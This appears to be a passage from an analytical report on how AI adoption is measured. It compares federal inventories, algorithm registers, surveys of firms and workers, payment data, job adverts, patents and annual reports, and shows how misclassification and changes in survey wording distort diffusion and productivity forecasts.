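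Earlier editions of the inventory show the growth of generative AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers 11 agencies whose total number of AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282, or from 6% of the total to 25%. All other uses rose by 54%, so the growth of generative AI didn't come from agencies abandoning older systems. The 2024 inventory had no question about technique, so that year's generative count must rest on other information, such as the agencies' descriptions.

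Comparing GAO's 25% for 2024 with Castellacci's 37% for 2025 is risky because they cover different agencies and different kinds of entry. But moving common office uses into a separate file should, if anything, have reduced the generative share in 2025, so the higher figure is some evidence that the increase was real.

### Registers of algorithms

A list restricted to AI can't show how much automation is rule-based, because it is supposed to leave that automation out. Some governments instead keep registers of algorithms, a broader category. Amsterdam and Helsinki started two of the first in 2020, and by 2024 there were 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide, according to research that Das and colleagues review.

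The Dutch national register is the most promising of these for measuring rules because it covers algorithms that public bodies use whether or not they learned from data. It can list hand-written conditions for granting a benefit as well as a model that predicts fraud. In principle, someone could read each entry, sort it by technique and calculate the share that is rule-based. The British register also covers "algorithmic tools", but it has no bulk download, so a researcher has to open its records one at a time.

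The result would still cover only what public bodies chose to publish. Studies of Dutch organisations have found that they disclose systems selectively and manage the registers very unevenly. An agency is probably more likely to publish a system that makes decisions about citizens than one that copies invoice details between screens. The registers would then contain many expert systems and few scripted robots, even if the robots were far more common. Two German register platforms that researchers examined did not require entries to be updated or keep earlier versions, so changes over time can't be recovered.

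### Insurers, banks and hospitals

Some regulators and industry bodies ask more precise questions about technique than those in general business surveys. US insurance regulators gave health insurers detailed instructions, so their survey results should contain little rule-based automation. Sixteen states conducted the 2025 survey, and 84% of the 93 health insurers that responded used AI or machine learning (NAIC, 2025). This figure probably includes less rule-based automation than the rate for any other industry, but it still combines narrow and general-purpose models.

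The figures for particular uses are harder to interpret because they combine use with exploration. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 71% were "using or exploring" AI for utilisation management (checking whether treatment is necessary and appropriate), 68% for approving treatment in advance, and 50% for detecting fraudulent claims. That 50% could include a company that had only discussed a fraud model with a vendor, so it isn't a count of deployed systems. Dependence on vendors also makes companies' technical answers less certain. Of the companies, 55% used third-party components in their AI, and 15% relied entirely on outside products.

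The regulators' earlier survey of 193 car insurers has the same problem. Its headline figure of 88% includes companies that were only planning to use AI or exploring it. The survey also left out generalised linear models, so the 88% covers more stages of adoption but fewer techniques than the 84% for health insurers, and the four-point difference between them isn't meaningful.

British financial regulators have come closer to measuring general-purpose models directly. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms whether they used AI and what they used it for. Three quarters of the firms used AI, but only 17% of the reported uses relied on foundation models, the large pre-trained models that include language models. From the first figure alone, a reader could easily have assumed that language models were already the main kind of AI in British finance.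 The 17% figure is two years old, though, and judging by the federal figures, such a share can change quickly.

The American Hospital Association's technology survey has asked US hospitals whether the predictive models in their patient records use machine learning or some other method. The second answer can cover both learned systems and rules. A risk score can be a regression that statisticians fitted to thousands of patients, which is a learned system in the sense used here, or a list of points that a committee of doctors agreed on, and hospitals could reasonably report either as a model that doesn't use machine learning. The answers therefore give at best a lower limit on learned systems and an upper limit on rules.

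### What the counts add up to

The table compares these sources. "Narrow learned" combines Castellacci's analytical and perceptual groups, and "general-purpose" means generative AI or foundation models. Where a source counts only general-purpose models separately, the narrow learned figure is a maximum, because the remainder may include other things.

| Source | What it counts | Hand-written rules | Narrow learned | General-purpose |
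|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castellacci, federal inventory, 2025 | 1,140 coded applications | Unknown; officially excluded | 63%, including any rules listed by mistake | 37% |
| Same inventory, allowing for uncoded entries | About 1,590 applications | Unknown; officially excluded | 45% to 74% | 26% to 55% |
| GAO, 11 federal agencies, 2023 | 571 uses | Unknown | At most 94% | 6% |
| GAO, 11 federal agencies, 2024 | 1,110 uses | Unknown | At most 75% | 25% |
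| Castellacci, company cases | 33 selected applications | Unknown | 75%, including any rules | 25% |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024 | AI uses at financial firms | Unknown | At most 83% | 17% |
| NAIC, health insurers, 2025 | 93 companies | Excluded by the instructions | 84% of companies use one or both kinds | Not separated |
| US regulators, car insurers | 193 companies | Not separated in the headline | 88% use, plan or explore either kind | Not separated |
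| British register of algorithmic tools, 2026 | 141 records | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The rules column has no percentages because every source that counts applications started from a list of AI applications. These sources can estimate how AI divides between narrow and general-purpose learning, but not how automation as a whole divides between rules and learning. For the lender, such a list would contain the fraud score and the assistant, a 50–50 split between narrow and general-purpose learning. It would omit the three rule-based systems, which are 60% of what the lender runs, unless they were included by mistake.

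The general-purpose column is more informative, but businesses differ from federal agencies in ways that affect it. Science accounts for 21% of all federal entries, and few firms do scientific work such as classifying plasmids or studying volcanoes. Castellacci codes scientific uses as "search", meaning they aim to produce new knowledge, and they are overwhelmingly analytical. Removing them from his federal sample raises the generative share from 37% to 44%, and the higher figure may be a better starting point for an ordinary business.

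Even this adjusted figure comes from federal agencies, which have little reason to use AI for sales and marketing, as businesses most often do. About half of the American firms that use AI use it for this, while only 6% of the coded federal applications served outside users such as citizens. Language models are well suited to writing adverts and product descriptions, so the general-purpose share is probably higher in business. Castellacci adds that rules on security and data make agencies more inclined to build their own systems. A small shop can't do that, and its only AI may be a chatbot subscription.

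Organisation size has a similar effect. Five large agencies supply more than half of the federal entries, and organisations of that size can afford specialists to build narrow models for particular jobs. Most firms are small and may use one or two applications, so a figure from the federal inventory is more relevant to a large bank or manufacturer than to the typical firm in a national survey.

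## Checking against payments, usage records, job adverts and company reports

Researchers can check firms' survey answers against other traces of AI use. Staff at the lender remember using the assistant, its subscription appears on a company card, and the vendor's servers log the conversations. The fraud score appears in job adverts for the analysts who maintain it, and the annual report may mention the assistant or the fraud score. The invoice robot, the if-then credit check and the menu chatbot leave hardly any of these traces unless someone calls them AI. These indirect measures therefore mostly detect learned systems, and several detect only general-purpose models.

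### Asking workers

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, has covered generative AI since August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming give the question as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The share of employed adults answering yes rose from 33.3% in the first wave to 45.2% in May 2026. It then fell to 40.5% in August, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

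The 4.7-point fall is hard to explain. It is unlikely to be chance, because with about 3,500 employed respondents per wave, random error on the change between two waves is roughly 1.2 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The season isn't an obvious cause either, since the rate rose between May and August of the previous year. Some workers may have stopped using AI, or the August sample may have included a different mix of people. For now, "40% to 45%" is a safer summary of 2026 than either figure alone.

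The survey question names generative AI, so few people would answer yes because they use a rule-based script. It misses fraud scores and other narrow learned systems, as well as language models inside software that workers don't recognise as AI. Respondents come from a paid online panel, which is not a random sample. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's figure for ChatGPT use is close to the figure from a survey that recruits people at random addresses, so the panel probably doesn't distort the rate much.

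Surveyed workers also saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation and reported which ones they regularly used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. Generative AI use accounted for only 5.3% of all work hours in August 2026.

A March 2026 household survey found a higher rate. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of US workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The survey defined AI much as BTOS does, and its examples also included virtual agents and voice recognition. Someone who had dictated a memo or typed a question into a menu chatbot could therefore have answered yes.

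The two surveys are much closer on recent use. Of the 55%, 30% had not used AI in the past week and 24% had used it every day, so 38.5% of all workers used it weekly and 13% daily. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives 35.2% weekly and 12% daily for the RPS in November 2025. The extra people in the Census Bureau's headline figure seem to be mostly occasional users, so weekly rates are better for comparing the surveys.

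The European data come from a better sample but are older. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 randomly selected workers in 35 countries. Across Europe, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the 12% figure is a poor guide to use today.

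### Payments

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes the best-known index of AI purchases. Ramp counts a customer as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service, and identifies these payments from merchant names and line items on receipts and bills. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026. Of all businesses on Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6% paid both.

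Ramp's index, which tracks firms' payments to AI vendors, mainly captures general-purpose models because those are what firms buy from these vendors. It would miss a fraud score that a lender's own analysts built, because the lender would not have paid an AI vendor for it. It also misses free tools, personal accounts and AI included in other software. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts firms that use Google's Gemini through their existing office subscriptions.

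The index's reliance on Ramp's customers is a bigger problem than any of these omissions. Goldschlag argues that without proper reweighting the index can't show national trends, because one company's customers don't represent all businesses. Firms that manage their expenses through a financial technology company are probably quicker than average to buy other new software. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, opens by stating that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, even though the figure covers only businesses on Ramp.

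Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* blames the official survey for much of the difference. It quotes the Bureau's notes from test interviews, in which some people first answered no but were in fact using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. These were false negatives, but the Bureau's wider wording only raised the official rate from about 10% to 18%, while Ramp's figure for December 2025 was 46.6%. The old wording therefore accounted for about 8 of the 37 points between the old official rate and Ramp's figure. Since Ramp's index also misses free use, most of the remaining gap probably comes from its customer base, with some from managers who still answer no by mistake.

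Some of the increase in the index since March may come from a change in method. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put adoption at 50.4% in March, and Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains that the company revised its method in June.

Payment data are more useful for measuring how heavily firms use AI. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. In the top 1% of firms, the median is about $10,200, some 600 times as much, and those firms account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams made up 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A measure of AI based on spending would therefore mostly describe programmers at a small number of technology and finance companies.

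### Usage records

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published analyses of conversations with their own assistants. These records cover only general-purpose models, so rule-based scripts aren't mixed in. But each covers only one company's users and leaves out non-users, so the records can't be used to calculate an adoption rate. They do show what people use the models for. Goldschlag reports that software development and writing made up about half of all use in Anthropic's first analysis, from 2025.

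Even that kind of result depends on how the companies sort the conversations. Bick and colleagues compared the three companies' data with their own survey, using a standard US government list of work tasks. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. One reason is that the sorting software has the text of the chat but usually has no record of the user's job. If the lender's lawyer asks an assistant to tighten a clause, the chat looks like editing, although the lawyer would call it drafting a contract. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task in the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

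The companies' data are more reliable for broad activities. Writing is the most common use both in OpenAI's chats and in earlier waves of the RPS. The worker survey is the better source for detailed tasks and for estimates of which occupations use AI most.

### Job adverts, CVs and patents

Firms that build AI have to hire people with the skills to do it, so researchers search job adverts and career profiles, collected by the data companies Lightcast and Revelio, for skills such as machine learning. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using Lightcast data, found that 1.8% of US job adverts in 2024 asked for at least one AI skill. This figure measures demand for specialists, so it can't be used as an adoption rate. Searching adverts would pick up the lender's fraud score, because the lender needs analysts to maintain it, but would probably miss the assistant, which anyone can use without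 specialist staff.

Unlike most other sources, job adverts name the tools, so a researcher could count firms looking for UiPath developers separately from firms looking for machine-learning engineers. That would give a rough view of both scripted automation and learned systems, at least among firms large enough to hire for each.

Much of the research using these data doesn't observe AI use. According to Goldschlag, researchers typically combine adverts and profiles with "exposure" scores, which predict how far AI could affect each occupation. Bick and colleagues tested several such scores against actual use and found that they explained 5% to 53% of the variation across occupations. A study that finds fewer adverts for exposed jobs may therefore include many workplaces where nobody uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger avoided this problem by looking for firms that advertised for "GenAI integrators",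 people who bring generative AI into a business. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) instead links Ramp's payments to Revelio's workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms. Researchers could use the same link to count the firms that buy AI but employ no AI specialists, and so estimate how much adoption is missing from the adverts.

Patents are further from deployment because they record inventions that may never be used. Patents counted as AI can also cover hand-written rules. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Inventing AI* (2020) found AI in nearly 16% of patent applications in 2018, up from 9% in 2002. One of its eight AI categories, "knowledge processing", covers representing facts and drawing conclusions from them, which is what an expert system does. Another, "planning and control", can include route optimisers that don't learn from data.

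An analyst who wants to count only learned systems could drop patents that fall in these two categories and no others. The count would be conservative, since some of the dropped patents cover systems that also learn. The International Patent Classification allows a similar split because it has separate groups for knowledge-based models, neural networks and machine learning.

### Annual reports

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file a yearly report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in it. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) rely on this rule to filter out hype. They extracted every paragraph containing an AI-related keyword from the reports of 510 large companies for 2016 to 2025. A language model then scored each company from 1 to 5 for each year, and the researchers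 checked the results by hand.

| Score | What the report describes | Example, 2024 | Share of firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta | 11% |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx | 10% |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes, with no emphasis on financial results | Fiserv | 61% together with score 2 |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy | 61% together with score 3 |
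| 1 | No current adoption, though the report may mention AI as a risk | Everest | 18% |

The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, and technology companies make up two thirds of those scoring 5. The 21% is close to the Census Bureau's rate for all firms only by coincidence, because the scale measures how important a company tells investors AI is, not whether the company has a working system. Fiserv, a payments company, scored 3 for a report stating that it currently uses AI in customer service, analytics and fraud prevention, but a manager there would answer yes to the Bureau's question. Yu and colleagues label score 3 "pilot", and 85% of banks received it in 2025, although banks have used fraud scoring for decades.

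The keyword search also doesn't separate techniques. The researchers intended to measure generative AI and deep learning, but most of the relevant paragraphs came from searches for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and their abbreviations. The search therefore includes a company that calls its rule-based automation "AI" but may miss one that calls its fraud score "advanced analytics".

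Across industries, Yu and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with Ramp's 2025 data. These correlations are good evidence that the three sources rank industries in a similar order. They don't show that any source's levels are accurate, because measures with very different biases could all put software companies first and utilities near the bottom.

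### When the vendor's label is wrong

Managers, job adverts and annual reports often use the seller's label for a product, and sellers have reasons to call it AI. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was material to what the company offered. Outside databases had applied the AI label to many of these companies, so the 40% is not a rate of fraud. MMC also found that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies.

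Later evidence comes mainly from individual enforcement cases, and some of the best documented involve hidden human labour. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its system removed the need for human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. Some of its misleading statements were in SEC filings, so the legal ban on such statements, which Yu and colleagues rely on, doesn't always prevent them. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand.

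Both cases concern how much of the work AI did. Cases about rule-based software sold as AI are harder to bring, because under a definition as broad as the OECD's, a company that calls its expert system AI may be telling the truth. So the lack of such cases isn't evidence that the practice is rare.

MMC's 40% figure is probably out of date. In 2019 a start-up needed data and specialists to add a learned component to its product. Today it can connect a rule-based workflow to a language model in an afternoon and accurately call the product AI, even if rules still handle nearly all of the processing. So outright false AI labels may have become less common, even though the label is now less informative about the product.

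### Reconciling two figures

Two adoption rates contradict each other only if they still differ after an analyst has aligned the unit, the period, the population and the kinds of system. A common puzzle is that 35% to 40% of American workers use AI in a given week, while the share of firms using it stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, as Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* notes. These are the details to compare:

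| Figure | Unit | Period | Population | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, Census Bureau firm survey | Firms | Past two weeks | Private non-farm employers | Any AI |
| 32%, same survey | Workers at those firms | Past two weeks | Private non-farm employers | Any AI |
| 41%, RPS | Workers | No limit | Employed adults under 65 | Generative AI |
| 35%, RPS | Workers | Past week | Employed adults under 65 | Generative AI |

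Whether a survey counts firms or workers makes the largest difference. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. So the 18% of firms that report using AI employ 32% of workers. The right comparison is between that 32% and the rate of AI use among workers.

The firm survey covers a two-week period, so the weekly worker rate of 35% is a closer match than the 41% of workers who use generative AI at all. A two-week worker rate would be between 35% and 41%.

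The worker survey includes government employees and self-employed people, whom the firm survey leaves out. Removing them would matter only if they used AI much more or much less than everyone else. Differences in population matter far more in other comparisons, such as those with McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisation. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

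The firm survey covers any AI, while the worker survey covers only generative AI, so the firm figure should be higher. It is actually lower, so comparing the same kinds of system widens the gap a little.

That leaves 32% of workers at firms that report using AI, against 35% of workers who use generative AI in a given week. These figures agree less closely than they seem to, because not everyone at an AI-using firm uses AI. If 60% do, they would make up 19% of all workers, and the other 16 points would have to come from the 68% of workers employed elsewhere. About 24% of that group would need to be using generative AI even though their employers reported no AI use.

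Part of the group works for government or for firms that answered "do not know", which tend to be larger than average. Staff also use chatbots without telling their employers, and this probably explains much of the difference between surveys. Allen doubts that such "shadow" use is still a major cause, because executives now report high adoption. But executives in one survey may know things that the person answering another doesn't, and in the Census Bureau's own supplement, more firms had employees who used AI than reported using it themselves.

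The same procedure does not fully reconcile two surveys of US businesses. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives produced the 78% at the top of Goldschlag's range, while the Census Bureau's survey produced 18%. Allen describes the 78% as employment-weighted, and the Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32%, so weighting explains 14 of the 60 points between the surveys. Restricting the executives' answers to language models lowers their figure to 54%. The remaining 22 points are a real conflict, because the two figures now have the same unit and country and nearly the same date, and the lower one covers more kinds of AI. Executives may know more about their firms, or feel pressure to report AI use, as Allen suggests. Firms that use AI may also have been more willing to answer one survey than the other. Asking the same firms both sets of questions, and then checking what software they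 run, would help to show which explanation is right.

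## Using adoption figures in forecasts of diffusion and economic effect

Forecasters usually either extend an adoption rate into the future to predict how many firms will use AI, or multiply it by a gain per user to predict the effect on output. Both calculations assume that the rate counts one kind of system, in the same way every year. A rate that mixes scripts, fraud scores and language models can therefore produce a bad forecast even if the survey behind it was careful. The worked examples of dilution, relabelling, rewording and comparison below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

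### Dilution

In a hypothetical economy, the share of firms using a general-purpose model doubles every year. Another 6% do not use one but report using AI in surveys because they have older tools they think of as AI.

| Year | General-purpose model | Older tools only | Measured rate | Growth in measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 7% | |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
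| 4 | 8% | 6% | 14% | 40% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% | 22% | 57% |

After year three, a forecaster who has only the measured rates of 7%, 8% and 10% fits a constant growth rate of about 20% a year and predicts about 14% for year five. The true rate is 22%. If the forecaster then subtracts 6 points for the older tools, the forecast for general-purpose models is 8%, half the true rate of 16%.

The last column is also misleading because growth in the measured rate quadruples, even though general-purpose use grows at the same pace throughout. Commentators would probably look for an event that made adoption take off in year four.

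Subtracting the 6% before fitting the trend solves the problem exactly, but only if the forecaster knows the number well. If the forecaster subtracts 5% instead, the method predicts a measured rate of about 17% in year five.

The example also assumes that the two groups of firms don't overlap. Large firms own more scripts and have adopted AI faster, so the first buyers of language models may well be firms that already answer yes. If all the buyers came from that 6% until every firm in it had bought one, the measured rate would be 6%, 6%, 6%, 8% and 16%. It would stay flat for the first three years while general-purpose use quadrupled.

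Dilution may have affected the real US series too. Allen reports that the BTOS rate grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. If 3% of all businesses said yes throughout that year because of older tools alone, the share with newer tools rose by about 140%. If only 1% did, it rose by about 83%. The 3% assumption is close to a worst case, because only 3.7% of businesses said yes for any reason in September 2023.

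### Relabelling and rewording

The measured adoption rate can also rise when no firm installs anything new. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms use language models and 200 others run scripted workflows. In the first year, all 50 firms with language models report using AI, as do 10% of the firms with scripts, so the measured rate is 7%. The software vendor then renames its scripting product "AI automation". The next year, 60% of the firms with scripts report using AI, and the rate rises to 17%. The survey's specificity, the share of firms without language models that it correctly counts as non-users, has fallen from about 98% to 87%. A forecaster who corrected both years with the first year's error rates would therefore still find rapid growth in adoption.

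A new name can also lower reported adoption. The share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 10–11% at the end of 2025 to 13.9% after the Census Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. But if the extra three or so points were all AI users who would previously have said yes, the published rate is now about three points too low. The renaming changed no systems, and according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the legal definitions of AI also stayed the same for the time being.

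Changes in the question distort forecasts more because they can be larger. Suppose a survey finds 9%, 9.5% and 10% in three successive rounds, then widens its question and finds 17%, 17.5% and 18%. Use grew by half a point per round under both wordings. A straight line fitted to all six points rises by about 2.2 points per round and predicts 32% six rounds later, while a forecaster who treats the jump as a break in the series would predict 21%.

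Few people would now mistake the break in the national BTOS figure for growth in adoption, since the Bureau labels it. The mistake is easier to make with industry figures. Allen's comparison of rates before and after the question changed shows increases of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Someone who ranked industries by growth would conclude that factories had suddenly started using AI. More likely, manufacturers were using it in offices, which the old question about producing goods had left out.

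### Comparing users with non-users

Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity by comparing firms that report using it with firms that don't. We can return to the survey of 10,000 firms with a true rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose that true users are 10% more productive than non-users.

Of the 825 firms that say yes, 350 really use AI, so the group is on average 42% × 10%, or about 4.2%, more productive than firms that don't use AI. The 9,175 firms that say no include 150 AI users, which makes that group about 0.2% more productive on average. The measured gap between the two groups is therefore about 4%, less than half the true 10%, an effect economists call attenuation.

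The size of the error depends on how common AI is. At a true adoption rate of 30%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the measured gap would be 7.4%. A researcher who repeated the study as adoption spread would see the apparent benefit of AI nearly double, even though the gain per user had not changed.

Attenuation also depends on firms with false yes answers being otherwise ordinary. If they answer yes because they have good scripts that make them 5% more productive, the measured gap is about 7%. The estimate is then closer to 10%, but much of it is the benefit of rule-based automation.

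A forecast based on the average gain from AI can be wrong even if the average is correct, because new adopters may use a different mix of tools from existing users. Suppose 40% of AI users have general-purpose models and gain 5%, while 60% have older tools and gain 0.5%. The average gain is 2.3%. If another 10% of firms, of average size, adopt general-purpose models, the economy gains 0.5%, but a forecaster using the average would predict 0.23%. If those firms adopt the older tools instead, the economy gains 0.05%, and the forecast is more than four times the actual gain. The average would also rise to 4.1% if general-purpose models reached 80% of users, even if no model improved.

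Measurement error affects comparisons between industries differently. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, a 10-point rise in true use raises the measured rate by only 6.5 points, so each measured point appears to have about 1.5 times its real benefit. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in 29 European countries and found that a 10-point higher adoption rate was associated with 2 to 5 points of additional productivity growth in periods ending in 2024. In US industries, a 10-point higher adoption rate among workers was associated with 3.7 points of additional growth, relative to trend, from 2019 to 2025.

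Those estimates are too large to be the direct effect of AI. Taken literally, the US figure means that a worker who starts using AI becomes 37% more productive. In the same researchers' worker survey, 43% of Americans used generative AI at work and saved time equal to 2.3% of all workers' hours, or roughly 5% of users' own hours. Misclassification could explain part of this sevenfold difference, but hardly all of it. Industries that were growing quickly for other reasons may also have adopted AI sooner. Bick and colleagues found no significant relationship for 2015 to 2019, which makes a simple long-running difference between industries a less likely explanation, and they stress that their estimates aren't causal.

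### Were firms slow to adopt AI?

Several early researchers took the low BTOS rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and asked why adoption was so much higher among workers and what that meant for productivity. Bick and his colleagues at the St. Louis Fed replied that the gap was "mostly illusory" and came from the narrow wording of the old BTOS question.

Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, used the same series in a September 2025 chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison recalls that it showed adoption among companies with at least 250 employees peaking at around 14% that July and falling to around 12% in August. The dip may have been real or just noise, but the figures covered only AI used in production, so they couldn't show whether companies were also cutting back in marketing or accounting.

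The starting level matters a lot for a diffusion forecast. Many forecasters assume an S-shaped curve, in which the number of users per non-user grows by a constant percentage. In BTOS that ratio rose by about 56% between November 2025 and early October 2026. If it grew by 50% a year, half of all firms would be using AI in 6.4 years starting from the 7% measured in BTOS in early 2025, 3.9 years from the 17% measured under the new wording, and 1.6 years from the 34% that Bick and colleagues projected.

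The dispute continued after the survey question was widened. Goldschlag still called diffusion "quite low" in many sectors after seeing the first results, because even in the information sector more than six in ten businesses weren't using AI for anything. By contrast, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The early papers were probably wrong about how many firms used AI at all, mainly because of how the question was worded. They may have been more accurate about how much those firms relied on it, which BTOS did not measure.

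Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure growth in percent or in percentage points. By Allen's figures, the BTOS rate for firms grew by 68% in a year, while workers' use of generative AI grew by only 31%. But the rate for firms rose by 3.9 percentage points and the rate for workers by 9.7. A forecaster who extends the percentage growth will predict that firms catch up with workers, while one who extends the point increases will predict that they fall further behind. Neither should be confident, because the firm series started so low that a few points of misreporting could change its growth rate considerably.

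### What firms planned and what they did

BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so researchers can compare these expectations with later answers. Highfill and Samuels did this for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. On average, predicted use was within 2 percentage points of actual use, although accuracy varied greatly between industries, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

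An error of two points is large relative to the roughly 4% of businesses that used AI in 2023. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of that year, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a period. The two were close by the end of 2025, when over 20% of businesses expected to use AI. Just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

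Firms' plans can also be an early sign that the pace of adoption is changing. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began climbing faster in August 2024, while the share already using it stayed on its earlier trend until the start of 2025. Allen notes that around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June.

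Adoption seems to have exceeded businesses' plans again since then. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. By early October, 24.6% were using it, according to Kent Applied's chart of the Bureau's data. Highfill and Samuels, who suggest that businesses have been learning to judge their own needs, want a longer series before relying on this, and the October figure is a good reason to wait.

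Even perfect agreement between plans and use wouldn't show that the survey measures the right thing. A manager who thinks of scripts as AI will make the same mistake when reporting plans and current use. The totals could also agree because opposite mistakes by different firms cancel out. And plans made under the old wording can't be compared with use measured under the new one, so the plans from the summer of 2025 are nearly useless as a test.

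*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Since 69% of the firms already used AI, most of the expected gain must come from firms using it more or better, which an adoption rate doesn't measure. It is more useful to ask firms how many of their staff will use AI, as *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) does for British businesses.

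### Forecasting questions

Forecasters who compete on accuracy need a published figure to settle each question, so any problem with the figure becomes a problem with the question. For example, a question written in September 2025 might have asked whether the BTOS rate would pass 15% by the end of the year. The rate was about 10% and rising by a quarter of a point a month, so "no" was clearly the better forecast. But the survey wording then changed and the published rate was about 18%, so the question, read literally, would have resolved "yes". A well-written question would include the exact survey wording and a rule for what happens if it changes.

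Forecasting questions can also resolve on worker surveys of generative AI, which mostly avoid counting scripts as AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%, compared with an actual share of about 4% in November 2024. The share was 5.3% in August 2026, which implies growth of around 16% a year since November 2024. Reaching 18% would take about 35% a year from August 2026. The experts may still be right, but people's use of AI would have to grow clearly faster than it has, and an adoption rate could rise for years without that happening.

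### What goes into economic projections

To judge whether AI is raising productivity, economists need to know how widely people have adopted it, how intensively they use it and how much it improves each task, as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, explains. Projections combine the same three measures, but the adoption figure they use is often a very different kind of figure from a survey rate.

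The best-known cautious projection is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of work tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI, and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will be profitable within ten years. He also estimates that AI cuts the cost of doing these tasks by about 14.4% on average. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an increase of about 0.66% over the decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

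This calculation doesn't use a BTOS rate, so correcting the survey would not change the result. The 23% used for adoption comes from a study of computer vision. The vision systems in that study are narrow learned systems, and a firm has to pay to fit one to each job. The savings come from experiments in which people used language models to write documents or answer customers. Acemoglu therefore combined the benefits of a general-purpose model with an adoption rate for a narrow one.

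That probably makes the estimate too low, since a firm that already pays for an assistant can try it on a new task at almost no extra cost. If the profitable share were 46% instead of 23%, the gain would double to about 1.3%. Acemoglu counters that the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. He lowers his estimate to about 0.53% to allow for harder tasks. His critics can dispute both inputs, but a more accurate count of AI users would not resolve either dispute.

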